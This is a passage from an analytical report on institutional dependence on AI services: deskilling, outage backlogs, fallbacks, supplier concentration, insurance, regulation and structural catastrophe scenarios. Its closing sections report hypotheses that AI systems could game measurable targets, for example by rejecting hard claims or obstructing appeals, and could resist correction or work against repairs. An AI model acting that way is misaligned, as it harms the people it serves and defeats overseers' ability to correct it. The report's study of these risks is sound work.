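Pedersen and colleagues think timing explains the difference from the Polish results. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their work without it on others, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it entirely. An earlier eye-tracking study found that doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when the AI was on. If that habit carries over to the next patient but disappears some time after doctors stop using the AI, both results could be right.

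The two studies also conflict less than their headline results suggest. The Norwegian figures are compatible with a fall of about 5 percentage points among the experienced doctors, which is close to the Polish result. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase, too few to tell much about them. The experienced doctors also differed from one another in ways the averages don't show. Three found more polyps after the AI period than before it, and three found fewer.

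Other colonoscopy research is mildly reassuring. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which doctors' unassisted detection did not decline after AI was introduced. Pedersen and colleagues caution that the doctors may have improved with three more years of experience.

### Why the results differ, and what nobody has tested

Whether people can take over seems to depend a great deal on what they could learn from the tool. A suggested reply shows a support agent what a good answer looks like, and the agent can use the same wording next time. A box on a screen shows a doctor where to look in one patient, but the doctor may learn less from it about how to search the next. The student who had always handed her programming assignments to ChatGPT had no earlier skill to fall back on, so longer use wouldn't have helped her as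 it helped the support agents.

How long people have used the tool also matters, and longer use can either help or hurt their ability to take over. Support agents had time to learn in three months, but after several years an office may have lost everyone who remembers the old procedure. The studies cover different jobs as well as different periods, so they can't be used to separate these effects.

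None of the studies measured what happens after an employer cuts staff because of AI. The support agents were all still answering customers, and the doctors were all still operating the camera. The Norwegian doctors worked without AI for months, but they had performed the whole procedure themselves throughout. Italy's ban lasted about four weeks, but the revised paper covers only its first four working days.

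There is no direct evidence of how an institution would cope if it had closed its manual process and then lost the service for weeks, and institutions are unlikely to agree to test this. Studies of skill give some idea of how well a trained person would handle one case, but the effect on a whole institution has to be calculated.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose an office receives 1,000 cases every working day. Its staff can decide 1,200 a day with AI and 300 without it. During an outage the pile grows by 700 a day, so after five days 3,500 cases are waiting. When the AI returns, the office still receives 1,000 new cases a day and has room for only 200 old ones. It needs 17.5 working days to catch up. In general:

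days to clear = days of outage × (arrivals − manual capacity) ÷ (AI capacity − arrivals)

Each working day of this outage adds three and a half working days of catching up. An outage of three working weeks would leave a backlog of 10,500 cases, which would take 52.5 working days, or about ten weeks, to clear.

Spare capacity on normal days matters as much as the clerks do. If the office had trimmed its staff until it could decide only 1,050 cases a day with AI, the same five-day outage would take 70 working days to clear. Overtime that raised the figure to 1,400 would reduce that to under nine. An office with no slack may therefore look well run until its first long outage, and may still be behind when the next one comes.

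Individual waits are shorter than the time needed to clear the backlog. If the office handles cases strictly in order, nobody in the original example waits more than three and a half working days. That delay could be fine for a parking permit but dangerous for someone about to lose a home. The office can decide 300 cases a day by hand, so it could deal with every urgent case on time if fewer than 300 a day were urgent and staff could pick them out. It should check that staff can do this without the AI.

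This assumes that 300 is correct. Managers usually get such a figure by remembering how fast people worked before they had the AI. If out-of-practice staff manage half that number, the five-day backlog rises to 4,250 cases and takes more than 21 working days to clear.

### Keeping enough people who can do the work

The office needs 30 clerks to decide 300 cases a day if each decides ten. Another 20 clerks would raise its manual capacity to 500 cases a day and cut the time it takes to catch up from 17.5 days to 12.5. At $60,000 each, the extra clerks would cost $1.2 million a year if they did no other work.

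The office could spend much less by training staff who already have other jobs, such as answering the phone or handling appeals. Most of the cost would then be practice time. If 50 trained people each decided one case a day by hand, they would use the working time of five clerks, or about $300,000 a year. Those cases could also serve as the blind sample the office needs to find errors its models share. Nobody has shown that one case a day is enough to keep the skill, so the office would have to measure speed and accuracy and adjust. It also has to decide in advance who will answer the phones during an outage.

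New staff are a harder problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that new support agents with AI resolved 2.5 chats an hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months to reach that rate. An employer that makes recruits learn the job by hand first gives up some of that gain. Learning by hand first may not always be necessary. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors. The safest course is probably to let recruits learn with the AI and then require each to pass a test without it.

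### Drills

A drill shows whether the plan works. Unlike in a test of a backup model, staff should have no access to AI during the drill, including through accounts on their own phones. Italians looked for ways around the ChatGPT ban within days, and a clerk with 40 claims to read would be tempted to do the same.

The main drawback of the drill is the backlog it creates. If the whole office works without AI for one day, it leaves 700 cases undecided and needs three and a half days to recover. If a tenth of the office does so for a week, it leaves only 350. Managers also learn more from the longer, smaller drill, such as whether people slow down as they tire and whether supervisors can keep up with the questions. Managers should choose the team at random and include recent recruits, because volunteers are likely to be the people who still remember how to work without AI.

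A hospital has to be more careful, since slower work can hurt patients. Its emergency department could start by having nurses judge each patient's urgency before they see the tool's suggestion. This would give the hospital a record of how nurses perform unaided, while every patient still benefits from the tool.

### Simple rules in place of a model

Some cases don't need a person or a language model. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 daily cases are renewals in which nothing has changed. A short program could check that the rent, income and household match last year's record, and extend the payment. The office could use AI to help write and test the program in advance, and the program would keep running in an outage, as the trading programs did.

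The remaining cases would be harder than average, so the clerks might manage 200 of them a day instead of 300. The office would then decide 600 cases a day without AI. A five-day outage would leave a backlog of 2,000 cases, which would take ten days to clear.

Rules go out of date whenever the law or the application form changes, so someone has to maintain them and run them regularly on recent cases. They are also crude. If the program wrongly renews 2 per cent of claims, it will make 40 wrong decisions in five days, so the office should mark every decision as provisional to be able to find the errors later. Some work cannot be reduced to adequate rules. A hospital that loses its note-taking tool can give doctors a one-page template, but they still have to type the notes.

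### A model on the institution's own computers

An office can also run an open-weight model on its own server, which removes its dependence on a provider but not on the local power supply. The best open-weight models are usually less capable than the best closed ones, and a model small enough for a modest server may be weaker still.

The office should measure the gap between the main model and the local one on its own cases, because a general ranking may exaggerate or hide it. Reading a standard form, for example, may not need the best model. If the main model drafts 95 per cent of decisions correctly and the local one 85 per cent, clerks will have three times as many bad drafts to correct, and they will need to read every draft closely to find them. The local model might still help them decide 450 cases a day instead of 300, which would reduce the backlog after five days to 2,750 cases.

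A server that can run a backup model might cost $150,000 and last four years. With part of an engineer's time, the total could be about $100,000 a year. That is less than paying more clerks, but it also protects against less. A model can't phone a tenant about a missing document, and it may fail on the same hard cases as the main model. Like any other backup, it also needs to handle some real work every week, or it may be no more usable in an outage than a manual process that nobody remembers.

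### Borrowed staff

Retired clerks and agency workers are probably the cheapest reserve, since the office pays little until it calls them. They will need working logins and a day or two to learn what has changed, so they are more useful in the second week of an outage than on the first morning. The office should also check whether other offices plan to call the same people. If the next county's benefits office uses the same AI model, it will lose service at the same time and need those workers on the same day.

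## When many institutions share a supplier

Choosing a supplier can go wrong in the same way as when offices all count on the same retired clerks, because a plan that is reasonable for each office fails when they all follow it. If one AI provider is more reliable than the rest, every office has good reason to pick it, but when that provider fails, they all lose it on the same day.

Economists and biologists studied this problem in banks after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009. In *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma*, Beale, Rand and colleagues (2011) looked at banks that make themselves safer by spreading their money over several kinds of asset. If many banks spread it in the same way, each is less likely to fail but several are more likely to fail together, and the damage to the economy tends to grow faster than the number of failures. So the mix of assets that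 is safest for each bank may be bad for the system.

### Ten hospitals and two suppliers

Suppose ten hospitals each need an AI supplier. Supplier A fails on 1 per cent of days and supplier B on 2 per cent, and their failures are unrelated. Every hospital prefers A. If all ten choose it, an average of 0.1 hospitals are without AI on any day (10 × 0.01). If five of them move to B, the average rises to 0.15 (5 × 0.01 + 5 × 0.02), so splitting is worse by this measure.

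The average treats ten hospitals down on one day as no worse than one hospital down on ten separate days. Suppose instead that harm grows with the square of the number down, so that one hospital counts as 1, five as 25 and ten as 100. If all ten use A, the expected harm is 100 × 0.01, or 1.0. If they split evenly, A fails alone on 0.98 per cent of days, B fails alone on 1.98 per cent, and both fail on 0.02 per cent:

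expected harm = 25 × 0.0098 + 25 × 0.0198 + 100 × 0.0002 = 0.76

| Arrangement | Average number down | Chance that all ten are down | Expected harm (squared) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten use A | 0.10 | 1% | 1.00 |
| Five use A, five use B | 0.15 | 0.02% | 0.76 |
| Seven use A, three use B | 0.13 | 0.02% | 0.68 |
| All ten use A, with B as a working backup | 0.002 | 0.02% | 0.02 |

The answer depends on how harm grows with the number of hospitals lost, and it may not grow as the square of that number. With these failure rates, an even split is better if losing ten hospitals is more than about three times as bad as losing five.

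Spare capacity at other hospitals can determine which side of that line a region is on. Suppose each of a region's ten hospitals treats 100 emergency patients a day and has to turn them all away if its AI fails, and each hospital still working can take 50 extra. If five hospitals fail, 250 patients go untreated. If all ten fail, 1,000 go untreated, which is four times as bad, so the hospitals should split between suppliers. If each working hospital can take only 20 extra patients, losing five hospitals leaves 400 untreated. Losing all ten is then only two and a half times as bad, and the region does better if every hospital uses A.

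Variety among suppliers is most useful where institutions can take over one another's work. Benefits offices usually can't decide one another's claims, so the harm from their outages is closer to proportional to the number of offices affected. It may be right for all of them to buy the most reliable service.

The arrangement in the last row of the table works far better than any way of dividing up the hospitals, because a hospital with a working backup loses service only when both suppliers fail. But B has to be able to take on all ten hospitals at once. If B fails whenever A's customers switch to it, the chance that all ten lose service goes back to 1 per cent.

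The figures also hold only if A and B share nothing important. If half of A's failures came from a data centre that B also used, both would be down on 0.5 per cent of days. The expected harm of an even split would then be exactly 1.0, the same as if everyone had chosen A.

### Banks as an ecosystem

In *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, and the Oxford zoologist Robert May compared banks to species in a food web. Ecologists had believed that webs with more links were more stable, until models in the 1970s showed that adding or strengthening links could make a web collapse. Haldane and May argued that bankers and regulators had made a similar mistake by looking at each bank's risks and paying almost no attention to the banking system as a whole.

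One of their models has equal numbers of banks and kinds of asset. If there are five of each, and a bank holding only one kind has a 10 per cent chance of failing, then all five banks fail together about once in 100,000 trials when each holds a different kind. If every bank instead holds a fifth of each asset, a bank fails only about once in 3,800 trials, but the other four always fail with it. Diversifying in this way makes each bank hundreds of times less likely to fail but makes total collapse 26 times as likely.

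That is a bad trade only if total collapse is much worse than anything short of it. If harm grew with the square of the number of failures, the identical banks would do about a hundred times better than the varied ones. Haldane and May reported that variety was also better in more realistic versions of the model. But the simple version is a weak argument for making hospitals use different AI suppliers, because it counts only the case in which everyone fails.

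Haldane and May were more persuasive about the three ways trouble spreads. When a bank fails to repay its loans, the loss is divided among its lenders and shrinks as it spreads. When a failing bank sells assets in a hurry, their price falls for every bank that holds them, so the damage grows with each new failure. Frightened banks also stop lending to one another, which leads others to do the same. Haldane and May thought hurried sales and the halt in lending mattered more than unpaid loans. They recommended larger reserves for the banks that could do the most damage, more variety among banks, and barriers that keep a failure within one part of the system.

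The physicist Neil Johnson objected to basing policy on simple models that had not been tested against data. According to Scientific American's *Can ecological models explain global financial markets--and make them more stable?*, he asked whether readers would board a paper plane enlarged to the size of a jumbo jet. The economist Thomas Lux, writing in the same issue of *Nature*, thought banking research needed what scientists already knew about networks. Johnson's caution also applies to the hospital example, because its figures of 1 and 2 per cent are invented.

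### Networks that absorb small shocks and spread large ones

Researchers disagreed for years about whether banks are safer when they have more links to one another. *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that this can depend on the size of the shock. In the paper's model, banks borrow from one another and also owe money to depositors, whom they must pay first.

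In a hypothetical example, ten banks can each survive a loss of $25 million. One of them fails and leaves $90 million of its debts to other banks unpaid.

- If it owed the money equally to the other nine, each loses $10 million and all nine survive.
- If the banks form a ring in which each owes money only to the next, the first lender loses $90 million and fails, and passes on the $65 million it can't absorb. Three banks fail before the loss is small enough for the fourth to survive.

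Now suppose the unpaid debt is $270 million. Each of the nine lenders loses $30 million, so the same links that helped the banks absorb the small loss now cause all of them to fail. If the banks had instead formed two separate groups of five, the failed bank's group would collapse but the other five banks would lose nothing.

Banks also have little reason to choose the safer network. In a working-paper version, Acemoglu and colleagues found that a bank considers how its failure would affect its immediate lenders but not anyone beyond them. The hospitals have the same problem, because a hospital that moves to B doubles its own risk while most of the benefit goes to the patients of the other nine.

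### Why an AI outage is not a bad debt

When a model goes down, every customer that relies on it loses the whole service, no matter how many others share it. A bank's unpaid debt, by contrast, can be split among its lenders, so if the bank leaves $90 million unpaid, nine lenders can each lose $10 million. An outage at one customer doesn't usually cause an outage at another, because losing note-taking software at one hospital doesn't affect the software at the next.

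Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier research that fits a supplier failure better. In networks where companies buy from one another and a shock passes along in proportion to its size, how badly the whole economy can do depends on how unequal the links are, and the number of links makes little difference. This is because trouble at a company that supplies nearly everyone doesn't average out. An analyst studying AI services should therefore worry more about one provider with thousands of customers than about whether those customers deal with one another.

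Bank failures and AI outages also have different remedies. A bank's capital can absorb a loss from almost any cause, and a central bank can lend money to a sound bank within hours. An institution's reserves against an outage cover only particular tasks. Clerks can decide claims, for example, but they can't read scans. No public body keeps spare computing to lend to a hospital whose provider has failed. But most outages end within hours, whereas fixing a fault does not restore a bank's lost capital.

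Some of the banking research applies to AI companies. A rush of customers from a failed provider to its rivals resembles a fire sale of assets, because each failure makes the next more likely. AI companies also owe one another money. Anthropic has committed to spend hundreds of billions of dollars with cloud companies, and if it could not pay, those suppliers would take losses much as a lender does when a bank loan goes unpaid.

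### What financial authorities know and what they suspect

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators in the world's largest economies, reported on AI in November 2024. It was most concerned about reliance on a few suppliers, markets in which everyone trades alike, cyberattacks, and poor models or data. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined similar risks in April 2025, covering the use of AI in banks' and insurers' decisions, in trading, and in attacks on the financial system, and firms' dependence on AI suppliers. Both mainly described what could go wrong as use of AI grew.

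Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, went into more detail for the scientific committee that advises the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that watches for threats to the whole financial system. They began with five known sources of systemic risk:

- Banks fund slow-to-sell assets with money that depositors can withdraw at once.
- Many institutions are exposed to the same event.
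- Institutions are linked to one another.
- A critical service has few suppliers.
- Borrowing makes booms and busts larger.

They then listed eleven features of AI and asked which of the five sources each could worsen. The difficulty of monitoring AI could worsen all five, and both the small number of providers and the similarity of their models could worsen four. The checklist is useful, but they call it speculative and incomplete. The count also doesn't measure how severe each risk is, so a feature that worsens two sources could be more dangerous than one that worsens four.

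The authorities' real-world examples include the insurer AIG's troubles in 2008, the American "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped prices to collapse and recover within minutes, and the CrowdStrike outage. None of these was a failure of generative AI. The table separates what people have observed from what the authorities infer, partly from evidence in other fields.

| Channel | Evidence so far | Still conjecture |
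|---|---|---|
| Many firms lose one supplier | The AWS failure of October 2025 disrupted numerous financial firms | Whether losing an AI model could threaten the financial system |
| Similar models lead firms to the same decision | Models from different companies often make the same mistakes | Whether this has moved a market |
| AI speeds up trading | Flash crashes have happened, but prices soon recovered and few institutions suffered | Whether AI will draw in slower investors |
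| People trust AI too much | In an experiment, people followed AI advice that conflicted with other information they had | Whether whole markets take more risk as a result |
| A newly discovered flaw starts a run | None | Whether customers would all abandon a model, and the positions they took on its advice, at once |

The first row has the best support and applies most directly to hospitals and benefits offices. The other rows depend mostly on prices and on people's fear of what others will do, which play a much smaller part in how a hospital works.

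Cecchetti and colleagues concluded that regulators' existing tools are probably enough, with some changes. They suggested adjusting how much capital and cash banks hold, strengthening the rules that halt trading when prices move too fast, and labelling financial products that use AI. They also noted that AI companies are not financial institutions and are mostly based outside the EU, so the authorities that oversee Europe's financial system can't regulate them.

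### A loss that more agents cannot dilute

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, August 2026) gives the clearest mathematical account of a shared model. Nagaraj and Lee work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own. The paper examines what happens when many agents, meaning AI systems that take actions such as making payments, run on one model.

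Suppose each agent independently has a 1 per cent chance of failing on a given day. In a group of ten, two agents, or 20 per cent, might fail on an unlucky day. In a group of 10,000, the number that fail each day stays close to 100, or 1 per cent, because independent failures average out. If there is also a 0.1 per cent chance each day that a fault in the shared model stops every agent, the whole group will fail on average one day in 1,000, whatever its size.

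Nagaraj and Lee measure this with expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst days. On the worst day in 1,000, the loss in the example is 100 per cent of the agents, and adding agents can't reduce it. The only ways to reduce this loss are to make the shared fault less likely or to have fewer agents depend on the same model.

When agents follow one another, one failure can lead to more. If each failure causes an average of half a further failure, one initial failure produces two in total (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), a multiplier of two. If people or software pay more attention to one another in a crisis, the multiplier rises when it can do the most harm.

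The paper also makes a stronger claim, that monitoring can't protect against irreversible harm and only prevention works. This follows largely from its assumption that no reviewer can step in before the irreversible action happens. A benefits office can prevent or correct most of the failures that worry it. It can switch to another model before an outage hurts tenants, and it can reverse a wrong decision and pay what it owes, though it can't undo an eviction. The paper's numbers are illustrative, and it leaves open how likely a shared fault is. It shows that the floor exists and that variety could lower it, but nobody yet knows how high the floor is.

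### What insurers will and won't cover

Insurers must either price these losses or refuse to cover them. They use the term "accumulation" for the risk that one event will produce claims from many customers at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies that each pay up to $10 million, and each customer has a 1 per cent chance of a full claim in any year. If the claims are unrelated, the insurer pays about ten claims a year, or $100 million, and very rarely more than twice that. If all the risk comes from one shared provider, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion about once a century. The average cost is the same, but in the second case the insurer must be able to pay $10 billion in a single year.

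*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) describes three broad classes of accumulated loss from AI agents. The first comes from single points of failure, such as the three model providers that account for over 80 per cent of deployments. Trout and colleagues include a model's retirement in this class, along with its faults, because retirement can change many customers' risks on the same date. The second comes from weaknesses that every provider's models share, which can affect customers who have no supplier in common. The third comes from agents interacting in ways nobody planned, which they compare to a bank run or a flash crash.

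They also gave reasons for optimism:

- Each provider runs several families of models, which tend to fail in different ways.
- Most companies that build on these models keep a second provider ready.
- Developers fix faults quickly and replace much of the technology every few months, so hidden defects have less time to build up.
- Attacks that could spread across many providers' models have so far appeared only in demonstrations, and none has caused a major loss.

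The second and third points are weaker than they look. Another provider may not have enough capacity for all the customers who switch to it at once. Frequent replacement removes old faults, but faulty updates have caused several of the largest outages. The absence of a major loss is real evidence, but it covers only a few years in which institutions were still learning to rely on these systems.

The limits insurers set on their own risk suggest more caution. Trout and colleagues report that insurers who cover AI explicitly tend to exclude large outages at model providers and to limit each policy to tens of millions of dollars. A hospital's AI insurance may therefore cover a mistake by its own software but not a large outage at a model provider it shares with other institutions. Older policies often neither include nor exclude AI explicitly. As of March 2026, over 90 per cent of insurers'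 exposure to AI agents was in such policies, so insurers could owe large sums for risks they never priced.

Trout works for a company that insures AI, and the report argues for a larger AI insurance market, but the authors' complaint about missing data is still fair. They know of nobody who systematically tracks what share of agents depends on the same few providers, and they guess that at most fifty people worldwide work full-time on failures that arise between agents.

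### Who oversees the suppliers

Regulators used to oversee technology suppliers only through the banks that hired them. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act now lets financial regulators examine important suppliers directly. *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (Muvija M and Young, 2026) reports that the EU designated 19 of these suppliers in November 2025, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, IBM and Tata Consultancy Services. The published list also includes telecoms companies, data-centre operators and consultancies, but no specialist AI developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

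Britain moved more slowly. Parliament granted the powers in 2023 and the rules took effect in January 2025, but they covered no suppliers until the Treasury named the first ones. The Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) lists the four companies covered from 13 July 2026: the British or European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. The Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA oversee them together.

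None of the four is a specialist AI developer. In January, a committee of MPs had called on the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026, but the July list covered only cloud providers. Some AI models may come partly within the rules because the designated companies sell access to them. For example, a bank buys Claude from a designated supplier if it uses Amazon's cloud, but not if it buys directly from Anthropic.

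According to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026), the designated companies must meet rules on governance, supply chains, cyber security, changes to their systems, and handling and reporting incidents. They must also deal openly with regulators, who can criticise a company publicly, attach conditions to its services, or ban it from serving financial firms.

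The ban is hard to use because cutting off a cloud company that thousands of firms depend on would cause the disruption the rules exist to prevent. Regulators would probably start with conditions or a ban on new contracts.

Both regimes apply to finance. A hospital may benefit if Amazon becomes more careful with updates for all its customers, but the hospital has no right to the information that banks receive. Banks remain responsible for their own plans, and designation doesn't mean that a regulator has approved the supplier.

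### Designation, disclosure, joint tests and required variety

Extending designation to the largest AI developers would fill some gaps. Rules on system changes could cover the sudden replacement of a model, and incident reports would tell regulators the causes that public status pages usually leave out. The cost would fall first on the developers, who would need staff and records for each set of rules, and then on customers through prices. Banks might also treat a designated supplier as an approved one and move even more work to it. Britain named its first designated suppliers a year and a half after its rules took effect, and by then AI companies had replaced their main models several times.

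Disclosure costs much less. From 18 March 2027, British financial firms covered by new reporting rules must send regulators a yearly register of their important suppliers. By comparing registers, regulators can find shared dependence that no single firm could see. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) explains that firms can't complete every entry because developers know their models' weaknesses, customers know how they will use the models, and commercial secrecy stops them from sharing this information. (Microsoft, one of the designated suppliers, helped to fund the research.) A yearly register will also miss changes when a provider moves work between data centres from week to week. A complete register would be valuable to attackers, so regulators would have to protect it.

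Information alone doesn't change the hospitals' choice, however. A hospital that learns nine others use A still faces a 1 per cent chance of failure with A and a 2 per cent chance with B. Disclosure is most useful for showing regulators where to look next.

In a joint stress test, institutions all assume that the same supplier has failed on the same morning, then add up the capacity their backup plans require. Suppose each of the ten hospitals sends 100 requests a minute and plans to move them to B, which has room for 300 more a minute. Each hospital would pass a test on its own, but together they need room for 1,000 requests a minute, so 70 per cent would fail.

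Running such a test on paper requires little more than staff time. However, suppliers have to reveal their spare capacity, which they may consider confidential, and a published failure could embarrass a hospital or alarm its patients. A live test is more convincing but could disrupt care. A reasonable compromise is to run the full scenario on paper and have two or three hospitals actually switch suppliers at the same time.

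Requiring variety among suppliers is the most direct remedy and the hardest to justify. Moving three hospitals from A to B reduces the expected harm from 1.00 to 0.68, but patients at those three face twice the risk of an outage. If one more note in every hundred contains an error under B, and each hospital writes 100 notes a day, the three hospitals will make about 1,100 extra errors a year. Those errors are certain and occur every day, whereas the benefit comes only when A fails. The rule could also achieve nothing if it only required different company names and both suppliers rented the same building.

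Beale and colleagues suggested that regulators encourage banks to differ from one another rather than order them to, which might allow smaller reserve requirements. A health authority could similarly pay the extra cost of supplier B for hospitals that volunteer to use it. If the authority bought AI for all ten hospitals, it would have its own reason to sign with both suppliers, because it would be responsible for every hospital's losses.

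It should probably use the second contract to give every hospital a working backup before it considers splitting them between suppliers. In the example, a backup with enough spare capacity cuts the expected harm to 0.02. Joint tests can show whether that capacity exists. If B can't reserve enough for every hospital, or a service can't switch quickly, splitting the hospitals in advance becomes more attractive, since the three already using B won't need to move when A fails.

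## Whether structural failure can become a catastrophe

If ten hospitals lose their AI on the same morning, the region's health care is disrupted but usually recovers within a week or two. People who warn of AI catastrophes mean something much larger. Whether ordinary failures can grow that large affects how much a government should spend on backups, compared with defences against attackers and against AI systems with harmful goals.

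Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, call a risk catastrophic if it affects about 10 per cent of the world's population, roughly 800 million people, but still allows recovery. They call it existential if humanity could never recover. Counting the people affected works badly for outages, though. A service with a billion users could go down for an afternoon and pass the 10 per cent mark, while most of those users simply waited. For service failures, it is more useful to measure the harm:

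| Level | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Costly disruption | Losses and delays that people can mostly make good | The CrowdStrike failure of July 2024 |
| Mass harm | Thousands of deaths or more, in a society that later recovers | A severe epidemic |
| Lasting loss of human control | People can no longer change how their main institutions work, and have no realistic way to regain that power | None so far |

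### A test for severe scenarios

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, divide stories of disaster into steps and ask for separate evidence for each. For a failure that spreads, the writer of a scenario should be able to name:

- the starting event, which can be small;
- the route by which it spreads, either because many services share one weakness or because each failure disrupts the next service;
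- any feedback, where later damage slows the repair of earlier damage;
- the barriers that should have stopped it, and why they failed;
- for a permanent loss, the reason nobody could recover later.

Evidence for one step is not evidence for the next. A failure may spread across a country without threatening its long-term future, and a service that is still down after one month may be working again after two. Sienicki and Sienicki treat gradual loss of control separately because it can happen without a disaster. A writer who describes such a loss has to explain how authority passes to AI and why people can't take it back.

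Scenarios with many steps are less likely than they sound. If a scenario has five steps, and each is 70 per cent likely once the earlier ones have happened, the whole sequence has a 17 per cent chance. The outcome itself may be more likely than that, because there may be several other routes to it.

### Why intent may deserve priority

When a service fails by accident, nearly everyone involved wants it restored. In each of the three large cloud failures of 2024 and 2025, engineers removed the original fault within about three hours. But an attacker can wait for the worst moment, then look for the backup and disable it too. A capable AI system with harmful goals might also resist correction. Sienicki and Sienicki note that staying in operation and gaining resources can help a system achieve many different goals, though they don't assume that every capable system would try to do either.

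A well-known experiment on networks supports putting intent first. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) compared two computer-generated networks, each with 10,000 points, or nodes, and 20,000 links. In one, most nodes had a similar number of links, while in the other, most had very few and a small number of hubs had a great many. The researchers removed nodes and measured the average number of steps on the shortest path between those that remained.

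Removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random left the paths in the hub network as short as before, but removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled the length of the paths. The hub network broke into small pieces after about 18 per cent of its nodes had been removed in this second way. The more even network broke up at about 28 per cent, and it made little difference whether the nodes were chosen at random or by their links.

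Albert and colleagues found the same pattern in a map of 6,209 parts of the internet. Removing 2.5 per cent of the parts at random did not change path lengths, but removing the 2.5 per cent with the most links more than tripled them. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a 2001 review, describes similar results for food webs, which survived the random loss of most of their species but broke into disconnected pieces when about a fifth were removed, starting with the best-connected.

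Random losses do little damage because they usually miss the hubs. If ten of 10,000 nodes are hubs, removing 500 nodes at random has a 60 per cent chance of missing all ten. An attacker could remove just those ten.

### Where the network comparison breaks down

A large AI provider is a hub, and hubs also fail by accident. In the experiment, every node had the same chance of removal and could fail only once. Real providers fail repeatedly, so an institution that depends on one can expect to lose its hub several times a year without any attack.

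Common-cause failures also hit some kinds of institutions harder than others, even when nobody targets them. CrowdStrike's faulty update hit hospitals and banks hard because so many of them had bought the same security software.

The experiment also measured whether nodes could still reach one another, but a hospital needs its AI provider itself and usually doesn't need to reach other hospitals through it. Losing a hub therefore hurts its customers directly, no matter how many other paths remain in the network.

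The argument for intent is still partly right, because accidents seldom remove several hubs for long. If three providers were each down 5 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, all three would be down together for about an hour a year. Someone who could attack all three would try to keep them down for weeks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that attackers can do more damage than unrelated faults, but weak evidence that an institution with one supplier is safe from accidents.

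### Competition that nobody can stop alone

Structural failures include outages, but a harmful arrangement can also persist for years because anyone who left it would lose too much. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that continue whichever people, companies or machines take part. Its example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. Persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

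Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped with the idea, wrote in a comment that such outcomes depend more on roles and market structure than on particular firms. Gilbert suggested asking whether a market has monopolies or unions, and whether companies have captured its regulators.

Critch's main story begins with software that helps managers run their companies. Firms that use it heavily outperform the rest, so their rivals adopt it too. Highly automated companies start trading with one another faster than banks and regulators can follow. Goods become very cheap, most people are pleased, and countries with strict rules relax them to keep up. Eventually the companies use up farmland, water and even oxygen that people need but machines don't. In other versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate instead of falling behind, but the outcome is the same.

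Most of these steps don't require anyone to intend harm. Managers buy the software because their rivals have it, and customers buy the goods because they are cheap. But Critch assumes that very capable AI can run companies and build factories without people, and that the companies' real objectives differ from what their owners would have chosen.

One reader objected that firms don't always adopt the most efficient method, since large companies can stay inefficient for years and customers can turn against them. Others, including the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, thought the main problem was still the goals of the AI systems. They asked why each company's AI would let the shareholders run out of air if it served them. Critch replied that serving the owners is a matter of degree. A board might tell its AI chief executive to consult the board less often because rival boards had already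 done so, even though every board would have preferred a general slowdown.

The risk of catastrophe depends heavily on how much it costs to keep people in charge. If one company automates everything and grows 10 per cent a year, while another of equal size keeps people in charge and grows 9 per cent, the automated company will be about 1.6 times as large after 50 years. Its rival would still be a substantial competitor. If human control cuts growth to 5 per cent, the automated company would be about ten times as large. Christiano expected the cost to be small. Critch agreed about the long run but thought the cost could be large while automation was spreading.

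Critch also tells a story that unfolds faster, in which two countries build systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically, and one malfunctions and starts a war. The war could kill far more people than a failed hospital system, and the AI involved could be less capable. Critch treats it as both an accident and a structural problem, since a better detector or less distrust between the countries could prevent it. However, the war is so deadly only because both countries had prepared weapons meant to kill, so the story doesn't show that civilian services can fail on that scale.

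### Targets that drift from what people want

The first part of Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) argues that trial and error works better for goals that are easy to measure than for goals that are hard to measure. It can show which message wins votes for a candidate, but not whether electing that candidate would help create the society voters want. Christiano expects AI to widen this gap, because it can try huge numbers of strategies for reaching any target that people can measure quickly.

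This could happen on a small scale in the benefits office. If the office rewards a system for closing claims within a week, the system can score well by rejecting the difficult ones. The office might respond by counting appeals, and the next version might score well by making appeals harder to file. Christiano thinks people will keep correcting such targets until the systems become too complicated for them to understand. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong.

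*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* includes this story among those that require neither malice nor incompetence. That description fits the early steps, where managers choose their targets in good faith. But Christiano presents the story as a result of failing to build AI that tries to do what its users intend, and in the later stages the AI systems work against large repairs. The full story therefore depends on AI that is both very capable and misaligned.

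Some readers found the post short on concrete detail. Christiano acknowledges that the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying and other familiar problems. Societies have long lived with those problems, so his story depends on AI making them too large for people to correct.

### When institutions no longer need people

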